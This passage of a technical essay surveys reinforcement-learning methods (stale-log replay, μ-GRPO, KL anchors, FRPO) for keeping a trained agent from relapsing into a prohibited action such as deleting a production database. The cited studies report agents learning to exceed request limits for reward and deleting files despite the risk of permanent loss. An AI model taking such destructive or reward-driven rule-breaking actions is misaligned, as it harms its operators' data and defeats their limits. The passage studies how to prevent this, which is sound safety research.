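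For Qwen3-8B, the fixed beginnings worked slightly worse than none, while the model's own recent failures helped a great deal. This suggests that a model learns more from a recording that resembles mistakes it still makes. But the two methods also differ in how often they use unsafe beginnings, since Self-ReSET draws on its stored failures whenever it has any, so freshness may not explain the whole gap. All of the training was also safety training, with no long stage of coding or mathematics afterward in which its effect could fade.

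Other safety methods also update old failures before reusing them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes training one model both to write attacks and to resist them. The method replays successful attacks but replaces each stored reward with a new one based on the current policy. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), an agent's failed trajectory goes back to the same model with an explanation of what went wrong. The model proposes corrected versions, and training replays those that pass a check. Neither method relies on repeatedly lowering the probability of the recorded action, so evidence on whether that works has to come from tasks where a negative is simply a wrong answer.

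### How GRPO treats a bad response

Most of that evidence uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average of its group. The usual version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token in a response has the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how bad a disaster was. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a task are safe and earn +1, while one deletes the database and earns −1. The deletion's advantage is −2.65. If the developer changes its reward to −1,000, the standard deviation grows in proportion, so the advantage is still −2.65. A developer who wants a deletion to count for more than a failed test has to leave out this division or weight the example separately.

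GRPO applies PPO's clipping to each token separately. For token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$, the ratio is $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Some tokens in an old response can therefore still affect the policy after clipping has removed the gradient from the others.

### Training for 1,024 updates on one batch

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied how old a batch of rollouts can get before training on it fails. GRPO typically performs about four updates on a batch before generating another, but they performed 1,024. Over a run of 4,096 updates, the policy generated new rollouts only four times, compared with 1,024 times under the usual schedule. They call their method μ-GRPO, where μ is the number of updates per batch.

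The first experiment used the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. As the policy moved away from the one that had written the solutions, clipping removed more and more tokens from the update, and accuracy levelled off early. The second experiment widened the range to between 0 and 5, so that clipping no longer removed negatives whose probability had fallen. The model learned quickly at first, which showed that the old solutions still contained useful information, but its accuracy collapsed partway through the run.

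Before each collapse, the average ratio on negative tokens dropped sharply, meaning that the policy was making the recorded mistakes far less likely than they originally were. In stable runs, the ratio stayed close to one.

This seems to contradict the earlier theory, in which weighting a negative by its importance ratio kept training stable. With the wide range, a negative token's weight is its advantage multiplied by its ratio, so the push against it should fade as the token becomes less likely. But the theory used one ratio for the whole trajectory, while GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token.

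### Five tests of which tokens caused the collapse

Tian and colleagues called a token a trigger if its advantage was negative and its probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of the recorded value. They then repeated the training, masking different parts of the negative responses so that those parts had no effect on the update.

| What they masked in a negative response | Result |
|---|---|
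| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The tokens after the first trigger that were not triggers themselves | Stable |
| The whole response, once it contained a trigger | Stable |

Masking the triggers did not help because their tiny ratios had already reduced their effect to almost nothing. The damage came from the tokens after the first trigger, whose ratios were still ordinary. Masking only those tokens prevented the collapse.

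The probability of reaching a token depends on every token before it. Tian and colleagues measure the change in that probability with the prefix ratio:

$$R_{t-1}=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho_j=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\mid x)}{\pi_b(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\mid x)}$$

Suppose a log contains three tokens. The first opens an administrator's credentials, the second lists the storage volumes and the third deletes a volume. Safety training has taught the current policy not to open the credentials, but has had much less effect on what it does after opening them.

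| Token | Probability, recorded agent | Probability, current policy | Prefix ratio | Weight in GRPO with wide clipping | Weight including the prefix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open credentials | 50% | 0.002% | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| List volumes | 80% | 80% | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Delete volume | 90% | 45% | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

GRPO pushes down the probability of the harmless listing command at full strength, although the current policy almost never reaches this point. The push is 25,000 times stronger than it would be if the weight included the prefix ratio, and each replay of the log repeats it.

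Tian and colleagues also prove that this mismatch has no upper limit, even if every later token keeps its recorded probability. Let m be the share of stored tokens that follow an abandoned beginning, and suppose the current policy is at most r times as likely to reach them as the recorded one. The chi-squared divergence between the situations in the stored data and those the current policy would reach is then at least

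$$\frac{m(1-r)^2}{r}$$

This divergence is zero when the two match. With m at 1% and r at one in 10,000, it is already about 100. The bound comes from sorting all the stored tokens into those that follow an abandoned beginning and those that don't. Comparing only the totals of these two groups can hide differences but can't add any, so the true divergence must be at least as large as the one calculated from the totals. The evidence that a mismatch causes training to collapse comes from the masking tests, not the proof.

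### Dropping negatives that the policy has abandoned

As a remedy, μ-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range but ignores the entire response if it is negative and contains a trigger. It repeats this check at every update, so a response can return if its tokens become more likely again. Tian and colleagues tested the method on five models, measuring average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

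| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates | Training time, GRPO with 4 updates → μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 → 18.6 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 → 18.1 hours |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 → 12.4 hours |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 → 25.9 hours |
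| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 → 51.3 hours |

With the remedy, old rollouts worked about as well as fresh ones for four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-Base-8B, μ-GRPO lost two points, while M2PO, another method for stale data, scored 50.1% but took almost twice as long. In a separate coding test, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% and standard GRPO scored 39.3%, but μ-GRPO took less than half the time. Each mathematics score comes from the best checkpoint in the run, so the table would not show a late decline.

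On average, the method ignored between 0.17% and 4.03% of tokens, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share was 15.24% while training on the first batch and below 0.4% after that.

The clearest evidence that stale negatives are still useful comes from varying the threshold for discarding them. When Tian and colleagues discarded a negative response as soon as any token had become ten times less likely, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.2%. Accuracy was 46.4% with a limit of a hundred times and 47.6% with a limit of a million times. The policy apparently still learned from negatives containing tokens it had become less likely to produce. The experiment cannot show how much each negative contributed, because a response can contain thousands of tokens and only one has to cross the limit for the whole response to be discarded.

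Old data did eventually lose value. A policy that trained for all 4,096 updates on rollouts from the starting model scored 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when it generated new rollouts every 1,024 updates. In both runs, each batch was large enough that training passed through it only once. A developer with 400 deletion logs would have to reuse each one many times, which could cause the same oversuppression sooner.

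### What this means for a long deletion log

Penalising a whole deletion log also discourages the harmless steps before the deletion, and this problem can be worse when the log is old. A policy that has changed since the log was recorded might not follow the same path, so most of the penalties would fall on ordinary commands in situations it no longer reaches. These penalties could make the agent worse at its normal work while doing little to prevent deletions.

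The trigger test may miss this problem in a long log. If each of 1,000 tokens has become only 1% less likely, no token comes close to the threshold, but the prefix ratio at the end is about 0.00004. The test can also discard a useful log. If an agent's chance of issuing the deletion command has fallen from 1% to one in a million, the ratio is one in 10,000, exactly at the limit. If the log came from another model, an unrelated token could also set off the trigger, such as part of a phrase that the current model no longer uses. The test would then discard the whole log even if deletion had become more likely.

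The test also needs the probability of each token under the policy that produced the log. Tian and colleagues saved these probabilities when they generated their rollouts, but a developer working from another company's incident reports would probably not have them.

The last step can still be dangerous when the prefix ratio is low. In the three-token example, the current policy deletes a volume on its own only about seven times in a million, but if a user gives it the credentials and asks for a list of volumes, it has a 45% chance of deleting one. Including the prefix ratio would make training match the policy's usual behaviour, so training would do almost nothing to correct this weakness. Safety replay is partly meant to protect against unusual situations like this one.

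One way to deal with both problems is to treat everything before the deletion as context, as Self-ReSET treats its stored reasoning, and penalise only the deletion command. The harmless steps then receive no penalty, and the prefix no longer affects the weight. Shi and colleagues similarly left the steps shared by failed and corrected attempts out of the penalty. Neither experiment tested this approach on a prohibited action that the policy had already stopped taking.

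### How replay schemes limit the age of their data

Most reinforcement learning on language models still discards each rollout after using it. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that generating a rollout only requires running the model, whereas collecting data in classical reinforcement learning can involve costly interaction with an environment. The difference is smaller for agents that search the web or run code. Several groups have begun to store and reuse their rollouts, and all of them have had to decide when a rollout is too old.

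Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a method that replays the most informative experiences more often. They give each stored trajectory a priority based on the size of its reward r, whether positive or negative, and reduce that priority with age:

$$p=(|r|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here ϵ is a small constant, Δ is the number of gradient steps since the policy generated the trajectory, and τ is 500 in most experiments, so the priority halves about every 350 steps. Training performs two updates on replayed data for every update on fresh data.

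The exponential comes from the effective sample size, which estimates how many fresh samples a set of n weighted old ones is worth:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{n}{1+\text{Var}(\rho)}\le n\,e^{-D}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the old one. The inequality holds because the variance of the importance ratios is at least $e^{D}-1$. Ma and colleagues then assume that D grows by a constant amount per step, which they call a heuristic. They compared three versions of training, and the table gives the peak results for four of their tasks.

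| Task | No replay | Replay by reward alone | Replay by reward and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine, success rate | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics, success rate | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, an easy version, score from −1 to 3 | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake from images, success rate | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Replay without an age limit was worse than no replay on all four tasks. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, resembles the database example in that some moves cannot be undone. Making priority decay more slowly, with τ = 1,000 instead of 500, lowered the peak Sokoban score from 2.30 to 1.50, and τ = 1,500 lowered it to −0.90. In the text version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, τ = 1,000 did best, so the acceptable age depends on the task.

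This priority favors catastrophes only at first. A deletion with a reward of −1,000 starts with about 1,000 times the priority of a success with a reward of +1, but after about 3,450 steps it ranks below a new success. After 10,000 steps its priority is about two millionths of a new success's, and the scheme removes the lowest-priority trajectories when its memory is full. A larger penalty only postpones the point at which the policy stops training on the deletion.

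Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, delete every rollout after ten training steps and favour those with large positive or negative advantages when choosing which to replay. They keep all the fresh rollouts and add half as many old ones, so a third of each batch is replay. Averaged over three runs and five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 11.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 15.9% to 16.5% at 1.7 billion and from 27.8% to 29.4% at 4 billion. The gain at 4 billion is smaller than the variation between runs, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

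In a test of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with one run per setting, accuracy was almost the same with age limits of one and ten steps, but fell from 16.6% to 15.3% with a limit of 60. Tian and colleagues needed wide clipping and a rule for discarding abandoned negatives to work with far older rollouts. With standard clipping, they also lost accuracy.

The way old rollouts entered the batch also affected Yoo and colleagues' results. When they drew the whole batch from a pool of fresh and old rollouts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, below the 26.7% it reached without replay. Adding deletion logs to a full batch of coding tasks may therefore be safer than replacing some of the tasks with logs, although each update would take more compute.

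*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* treats the age limit as a question of cost. Its simplest design stores rollouts in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, each new rollout pushes out the oldest. If it holds 10,000 rollouts and the policy adds 500 per update, nothing in it is more than about 20 updates old. A blog summary of the work, *RL Experience Replay* (2026), gives the noise in each update as

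$$\bar\sigma^2\!\left(\frac NR\right)\left(\frac1B+\frac1N+\frac cR\right)$$

where N is the size of the buffer, R the number of new rollouts per update, B the batch size and c the correlation between stored samples. The first factor is the noise in one sample, which increases with the age N/R. A larger buffer adds variety and so reduces the second factor, but it also makes the samples older. The best size balances the two against the cost of generating rollouts.

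According to the same summary, generating rollouts can take more than 80% of the compute, and on mathematics problems replay cut this computation by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. It also delayed or prevented the collapse that sometimes follows a peak in accuracy. *ReFlow* (2026), however, describes it as still unclear whether replay can make training more efficient without harming the final model.

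### Old failures cause more trouble than old successes

Several of these methods treat successes and failures differently. RLEP, a method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, replays only trajectories verified as correct. *RL Experience Replay* describes a buffer variant that reserves part of its space for correct rollouts, because noise from stale data does the most harm in failed rollouts. This agrees with the μ-GRPO experiments, where training stayed stable once the abandoned negatives were removed.

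In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues lower the baseline to put more emphasis on good samples, or raise it to penalise bad ones more. *RL Experience Replay* reports that training with this loss, which does not use importance ratios, was more stable than with GRPO under heavy replay.

Balanced policy optimisation with adaptive clipping (BAPO), a 2025 method by Xi, Guo and colleagues, addresses the same imbalance. They found that negative samples can dominate the update when a policy trains on stale data, which suppresses useful behaviour and can make the gradients explode. BAPO adjusts the clipping limits during training so that positive samples contribute more to the update.

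A replay buffer of deletion logs is completely unbalanced because every example is a failure. Keeping the replay share small limits the logs' effect on the whole batch, but they may still be the only examples involving a production database. The policy would then learn what to avoid in such cases without any example of how to finish the task. Adding logs in which an agent handled such a database correctly would fix this and also allow GRPO to compare the deletions with successes.

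### Why safety replay needs the data these schemes discard

These schemes discard data because it is old, but the oldest data is the most important for safety replay. Discarding by age keeps a mathematics model learning, and little is lost when an old wrong answer is deleted because the current policy still produces plenty of new ones. But a policy that has learned not to delete databases produces no new deletions, so its old logs are the only examples left, and the same rule would gradually remove them all.

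Self-ReSET has this limitation too. It discards its oldest unsafe beginnings first, so that the stored failures match the current policy. This works while the model still makes mistakes. If the model stopped making them for a long time, the method would have no recent failures to replay, even if the model was slowly becoming less safe.

A developer shouldn't judge safety data by effective sample size, the usual measure. If the current policy has a divergence of 10 from the one that produced 400 deletion logs, those logs are worth at most about 0.02 of a fresh sample. That is a reasonable estimate of how useful they are for estimating the current policy's average reward. But the developer already knows that deleting the database is bad, and is replaying the logs to keep deletions rare.

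A developer could exempt the safety data from the age limit and store it separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this for a control task, keeping safe and unsafe experience in two buffers. It continues to replay the unsafe one after violations become rare, so that the agent's safety predictor does not forget earlier kinds of failure. The predictor's labels stay fixed, as they do for Lipton and colleagues' danger classifier, so old data is easier to use for it than for a policy. For a language model, a separate buffer would preserve the logs, but the developer would still need a loss that makes training on them safe.

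## Alternatives to replaying the recorded action: fresh attempts, anchors and sturdier first training

As the policy changes, the action recorded in an old deletion log becomes less representative of what the policy would do, but the situation in which it was taken remains dangerous. A developer can therefore discard the action and reuse the situation, either by having the current policy choose a new action or by comparing its probabilities there with those of an earlier, safer version. The developer can also change the first training stage so that the prohibition on such deletions is harder to lose later.

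### Fresh attempts at the old situation

Fresh attempts avoid staleness, but training on them can only penalise mistakes that the current policy still makes. Suppose GRPO has the agent make 16 attempts at a rebuilt situation, with a reward of −1 for deleting the database and +1 for anything safe. If all 16 attempts are safe, each reward equals the group average, so the group contributes no gradient.

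| Probability of a deletion per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

If deletion occurs in one of every 1,000 attempts, about 62 of every 63 groups use compute but provide no training signal about deletion. Starting each attempt partway along an unsafe course of action, as Self-ReSET does, would make deletion more likely to occur.

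### One stored deletion among fresh attempts

The developer could instead replace one of the 16 attempts with a recorded deletion. The group's average reward is then 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.484, which gives these advantages:

$$A_{\text{deletion}}=\frac{-1-0.875}{0.484}\approx-3.87,\qquad A_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1-0.875}{0.484}\approx+0.26$$

Every such group now has unequal rewards, but the importance ratio shrinks the deletion's contribution. If the recorded agent had a 1% chance of deleting the database and the current agent has a 0.1% chance, the ratio is 0.1 and the −3.87 becomes −0.39. If the current agent's chance is one in a million, the −3.87 becomes −0.0004. The safe attempts keep their +0.26 because they are fresh. With standard clipping, the deletion would contribute nothing in either case, and the stored log would only give the safe attempts a positive advantage.

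Without clipping, the shrunken negative still causes most of the drop in the deletion's probability, p. In the earlier toy model, where a single logit controls p, the 15 safe attempts together push that logit down by about 3.87p. The stored deletion pushes it down by 3.87p/0.01, 100 times as much. The positive advantages mainly reinforce whichever safe responses the agent happened to give.

By the same arithmetic, whether a stored negative is better than fresh attempts alone depends on how often the agent that produced the log deleted the database. A group of 16 fresh attempts contains 16p deletions on average, so its average push is about 62p. The mixed group's push is about 390p, or six times as strong, and it comes with every group, whereas fresh attempts give one large push every 63 groups or so. But if the log came from an agent that deleted the database half the time, the mixed group's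 push would be only about 12p, a fifth of what fresh attempts provide. None of these pushes would keep the probability of deletion at one in a million against much drift.

### On-Policy Replay: old prompts with new answers

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of situation replay in which the model imitates good answers and never receives a penalty. After each task, the latest model answers a sample of old prompts. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones go into the training data for the next task.

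The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. They measured forgetting as the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this change was −13.93 points without replay, and the table shows the results with replay.

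| Replay budget | Stored reference answers | The model's own best answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.27 | −2.29 |
| 2% | −3.89 | −1.71 |
| 5% | −3.53 | −1.43 |
| 10% | −1.37 | −0.65 |

Replaying the model's own answers roughly halved the remaining loss at every budget. The researchers explain this with a bound from earlier work, under which forgetting from a small update is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one, averaged over old prompts. An answer that was already likely under the old model produces only a small gradient, so replaying it changes the model little but pulls it back if it drifts.

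Using fresh answers was not enough by itself. When the researchers replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead, at a 10% budget, the loss was 3.47 points, more than with the stored reference answers. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well overall but let through fluent wrong answers on one set of arithmetic problems. The same ranking would let an agent rehearse a reckless clean-up it was confident about, so safety replay needs a scorer that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

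This result is encouraging for skills but less so for preventing a rare disaster, because imitating safe responses does little to make an already improbable deletion less likely.

### Online safety rewards for agents

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used fresh attempts with penalties to train agents that call tools. They built 2,353 tasks: 2,000 harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless. Each task had a checklist covering the agent's choice of tools, the arguments it passed to them, its final response and its helpfulness. The agent made eight attempts per task, and GRPO compared their scores. Breaking a strict criterion brought a penalty for that whole part of the checklist, so an agent could not offset a forbidden tool call by satisfying lesser criteria in the same part.

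For a comparison with stored negatives, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write 12 responses to each task, scored them with the same checklist, and used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. They also trained models to imitate safe trajectories. The table gives the average risk score on four safety benchmarks and then the score on a test of ordinary tool use, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | DPO on stored pairs | Imitation | GRPO with checklists |
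|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 / 83.7 | 37.6 / 60.7 | 39.1 / 57.6 | 15.9 / 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 / 85.3 | 11.8 / 0.2 | 38.1 / 57.0 | 24.8 / 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 / 68.4 | 6.9 / 0.0 | 36.8 / 65.0 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

The two models with the lowest risk scores had collapsed, and repeated text or failed to call tools. Loye and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to its fixed pairs, which no longer match the policy as it changes. The pairs for all three models apparently came from Qwen3-8B, and only the two models trained on another model's responses collapsed, which fits this explanation. But DPO also used the same learning rate as GRPO, which may have been too high for it, and trained only on the pairs. The result is therefore evidence against training only on stored pairs, but weaker evidence about adding a small share of them to other training.

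Training on fresh attempts was not always stable. GRPO also destroyed GLM-4.7-Flash's ability to call tools when it used simpler rewards, such as a single verdict from a guard model.

In one test case, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". The model trained with checklists asked for confirmation, while most of the other trained models deleted files despite the risk of permanent loss. This resembles the database example, but it is a single case, and the model had no later training stage in which it could lose the behavior. The Qwen models also began with risk scores above 50%, so their groups of attempts would often have included both safe and unsafe ones. The researchers recommend human confirmation for high-impact actions.

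*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) applied a penalty while an agent was learning to do useful work, on tasks where breaking a rule could increase its reward. In one task, the agent could finish more jobs by making more requests to an outside service than its instructions allowed. Training Qwen3.5-4B on task reward alone taught it to break such rules, even when only a quarter of its training tasks offered the opportunity. After 128 updates, it exceeded the request limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts at that task.

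Subtracting one point from the reward for any violation changed this. An agent trained with the penalty on resource tasks completed 89.1% of 32 unfamiliar tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for an agent trained without it. Both finished all of the work. The penalty only partly removed violations an agent had already learned, which is a reason to include safety rewards from the start of the later stage. Shen also shows that the penalty must exceed the extra reward an agent can earn by breaking the rule, or breaking it remains the best strategy.

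*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fresh attempts alone preserved ordinary usefulness better than supervised safety training but did worse on overall safety and over-refusal. Doing the supervised training first and the reinforcement learning second improved safety while maintaining general performance. This makes sense if the first stage teaches safe responses that the agent would rarely have found by itself, and the second corrects the mistakes it still makes.

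### Why an ordinary anchor misses a rare change

An anchor keeps the policy near an earlier, safer version, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. The usual form in reinforcement learning subtracts a KL penalty from the reward R:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E[R]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that the average covers the situations s that the current policy reaches. Like an average safety score, it can therefore hide a large change in a rare situation.

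Suppose the safe policy deletes a reachable database one time in a million, and the current policy has drifted until it does so half the time. The divergence at that decision is large, about 6.2. But if the decision comes up in one task in 1,000, and each task has 1,000 tokens, it adds only 0.000006 to the average divergence per token. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, ordinary fine-tuning moved models by 0.02 to 0.3 per token, at least 3,000 times as much.

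Estimating the penalty from samples makes this worse. GRPO implementations often estimate it from only the token the policy chose, as r − ln r − 1, where r is that token's probability under the safe policy divided by its probability under the current one. Suppose the deletion's probability has risen from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the only alternative is to ask. The true divergence is then 0.0059. The estimate is 0.0000005 if the agent asks, about 12,000 times too small, and 5.9 if it deletes the database. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from the rare samples that contain the deletion, just as with the reward.

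### Anchoring on stored dangerous situations

The developer can solve both problems by putting the stored situations into every batch and calculating the divergence over all possible tokens at the point where the recorded agent went wrong. The current policy then doesn't have to reach the situation or choose the deletion. This method also needs no importance ratio, so the developer doesn't have to know how likely the recorded agent was to act as it did.

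The toy model shows how much this helps. If the penalty acts on one stored situation per step, with the same maximum strength factor of 0.05 as before, it lowers the deletion's logit by

$$0.05\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

where q is the safe policy's probability of one in a million. This balances the drift of 0.001 when p reaches about 0.25%. If the situation appeared only once in 1,000 steps, the pull could not match the drift at any value of p. Even with replay, the anchor is weaker in this model than a ratio-weighted negative, which held the deletion at 0.02%, or output matching, which held it near one in a million.

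The direction of the divergence also matters. The penalty above averages over the current policy's actions, so it penalizes actions the safe policy would not take. Swapping the two policies gives the forward version, which averages over the safe policy's actions and penalizes the current policy for abandoning them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends the forward version for mathematics, because samples from the old model act as an "anchor dataset" that keeps its range of solutions in use. The forward version suits a skill but is less suited to a prohibition, because the safe policy's actions almost never include the deletion. In the toy model, a forward penalty of the same strength would let the deletion reach 2%, eight times the level under the penalty above.

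The gap is larger if the new reward favours the prohibited action. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of an action by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the action's extra reward. For a deletion worth an extra 0.5 and β = 0.05, this raises the probability from one in a million to about 2%. For the forward version, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total probability of all the less rewarding strategies. Here that limit is about β/Δ, or 10%, so the policy would delete the database at least 90% of the time, even with the penalty active. Either anchor can slow accidental drift, but it can't make up for a reward function that rewards the agent for doing damage.

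Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Anchor* that an anchor's effect depends heavily on where it applies. They trained a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance between the new and old weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. A large network has many weight settings at the same distance from the original, and some are unsafe.

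One alternative stores a few dangerous prompts and, for each, the safe model's final hidden state, the internal vector from which it predicts the next token. During later training, a penalty keeps the new hidden states close to the stored ones. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The average rate of harmful responses was 70.7% with no defence, 52.5% with Lisa (a method that restricts how far the weights move) and 5.7% with eight stored prompts. Task performance was almost unchanged, and even one stored prompt kept the rate below 10%.

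This supports anchoring on the dangerous situations, and the attack was harsher than ordinary task training. But one prompt can represent many only because refusals are so uniform. Caution in handling data varies more, so it would probably need anchors at many decision points.

Some methods vary the anchor's strength instead of adding dangerous prompts. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to safety-related tokens, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) strengthens it when a separate model judges the current training example to be risky. Neither adjustment would help with deletions if the later stage contained only harmless coding tasks, because nothing in the batch would trigger it. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) finds that when half of the fine-tuning data is harmful, most regularisation-based defences still leave the model much more harmful than it was originally.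 Its own method, which constrains the most harmful responses to individual prompts as well as the average, kept harm close to the original level.

Anchors can also obstruct new learning. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues tied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a copy of itself, the model lost 1.00 point to forgetting, compared with 2.29 under On-Policy Replay. However, its final score on summarising meetings was 27.8, against 63.8 under On-Policy Replay, because the task required a large change from the original model. Restricting the anchor to dangerous situations should reduce this interference.

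An anchor's usefulness also depends on the quality of the policy it copies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL constraint can become unreliable for a very capable agent when the anchor is a model that predicts a trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself. They consider current systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their language-model experiment suggested that the result may matter in practice. In the database example, the simpler risk is that an anchor preserves the safe version's faults, as output matching can.

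### Sturdier first training

Replay and anchors only work if whoever runs the later stage uses them. A company that adapts another developer's model may not have the deletion logs, or may not know that it needs them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* instead proposes fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), a method for the first stage that is intended to produce a policy that stays safe after ordinary later training.

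Standard training maximises the reward of the current policy π. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all the policies Q that later training might plausibly produce from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The radius ρ limits how far Q can be from π, on average over prompts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before safety training. FRPO doesn't have to search for the worst Q, because a formula gives it directly. The worst Q multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\lambda}$, so the lowest-scoring responses gain the most. For a chosen λ, this turns the first part of the objective into

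$$-\lambda\,\ln\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

When λ is very large, the objective is the ordinary average reward, and the method becomes GRPO. When λ is small, bad responses count for more. The researchers used λ = 0.2 with rewards between 0 and 1. At that setting, a rare response with a reward of 0 among responses with a reward of 1 lowers the objective about 29 times as much as it would lower an ordinary average. Training therefore pushes the policy to remove its worst responses, even if it rarely gives them.

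The researchers trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful prompts, rewarding safety, and 1,000 harmless ones, rewarding helpfulness. They trained other copies with GRPO on the same data and kept all the models about equally far from their starting points. The two methods produced similar levels of safety at first.

The models then went through ordinary supervised training on either Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. After Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and gave less harmful responses. GSM8K damaged Mistral's safety more severely, and FRPO slowed the loss without preventing it. The FRPO model solved 56.2% of the mathematics problems and the GRPO model 55.5%, so FRPO's better safety did not come from failing to learn the new task. FRPO also kept more safety than GRPO across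 48 further combinations of datasets, learning rates and training methods.

Which method did better depended on how far later training moved the model. GRPO had the higher safety reward while the model was still close to its starting point, because GRPO had optimised the average directly, but FRPO had the higher reward once the model had moved further. A developer who tested only a short later stage could therefore choose the wrong method.

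One experiment used reinforcement learning for the later stage, which makes it closer to the database example. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on 15,000 prompts, rewarding helpfulness. Responses became longer, including those to harmful requests, and all the models became less safe. Models trained with a smaller λ kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness, so sturdier first training shifted the trade-off between the two but did not remove it.

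The method can also help outside safety. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. After the fine-tuning, its mathematics score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% when the first training used GRPO, but only to 64.5% when it used FRPO with λ = 2. The coding scores were almost identical.

FRPO still learns from the policy's own attempts, so counting a deletion 29 times as heavily has no effect if none of the eight attempts in a group contains one. A developer whose first training stage relies on other agents' logs would need to add a stage of fresh attempts while the agent still makes the mistake often enough for it to appear in them. Later training can also move the policy outside the range that FRPO prepared it for. Even within that range, the policy could change drastically in a few rare situations, because ρ limits only the average change over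 all prompts.

Sturdier first training and replay can work together. In one further test, the researchers had the safety-trained models write new responses to 5% of the safety prompts, then added these responses to the GSM8K data. FRPO with this replay preserved the safety reward better than GRPO, including a version of GRPO also trained to be robust to small changes in the weights.

### What each method needs and how it fails

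The table compares the methods when the prohibited action has become rare and later training gives no reward for avoiding it.

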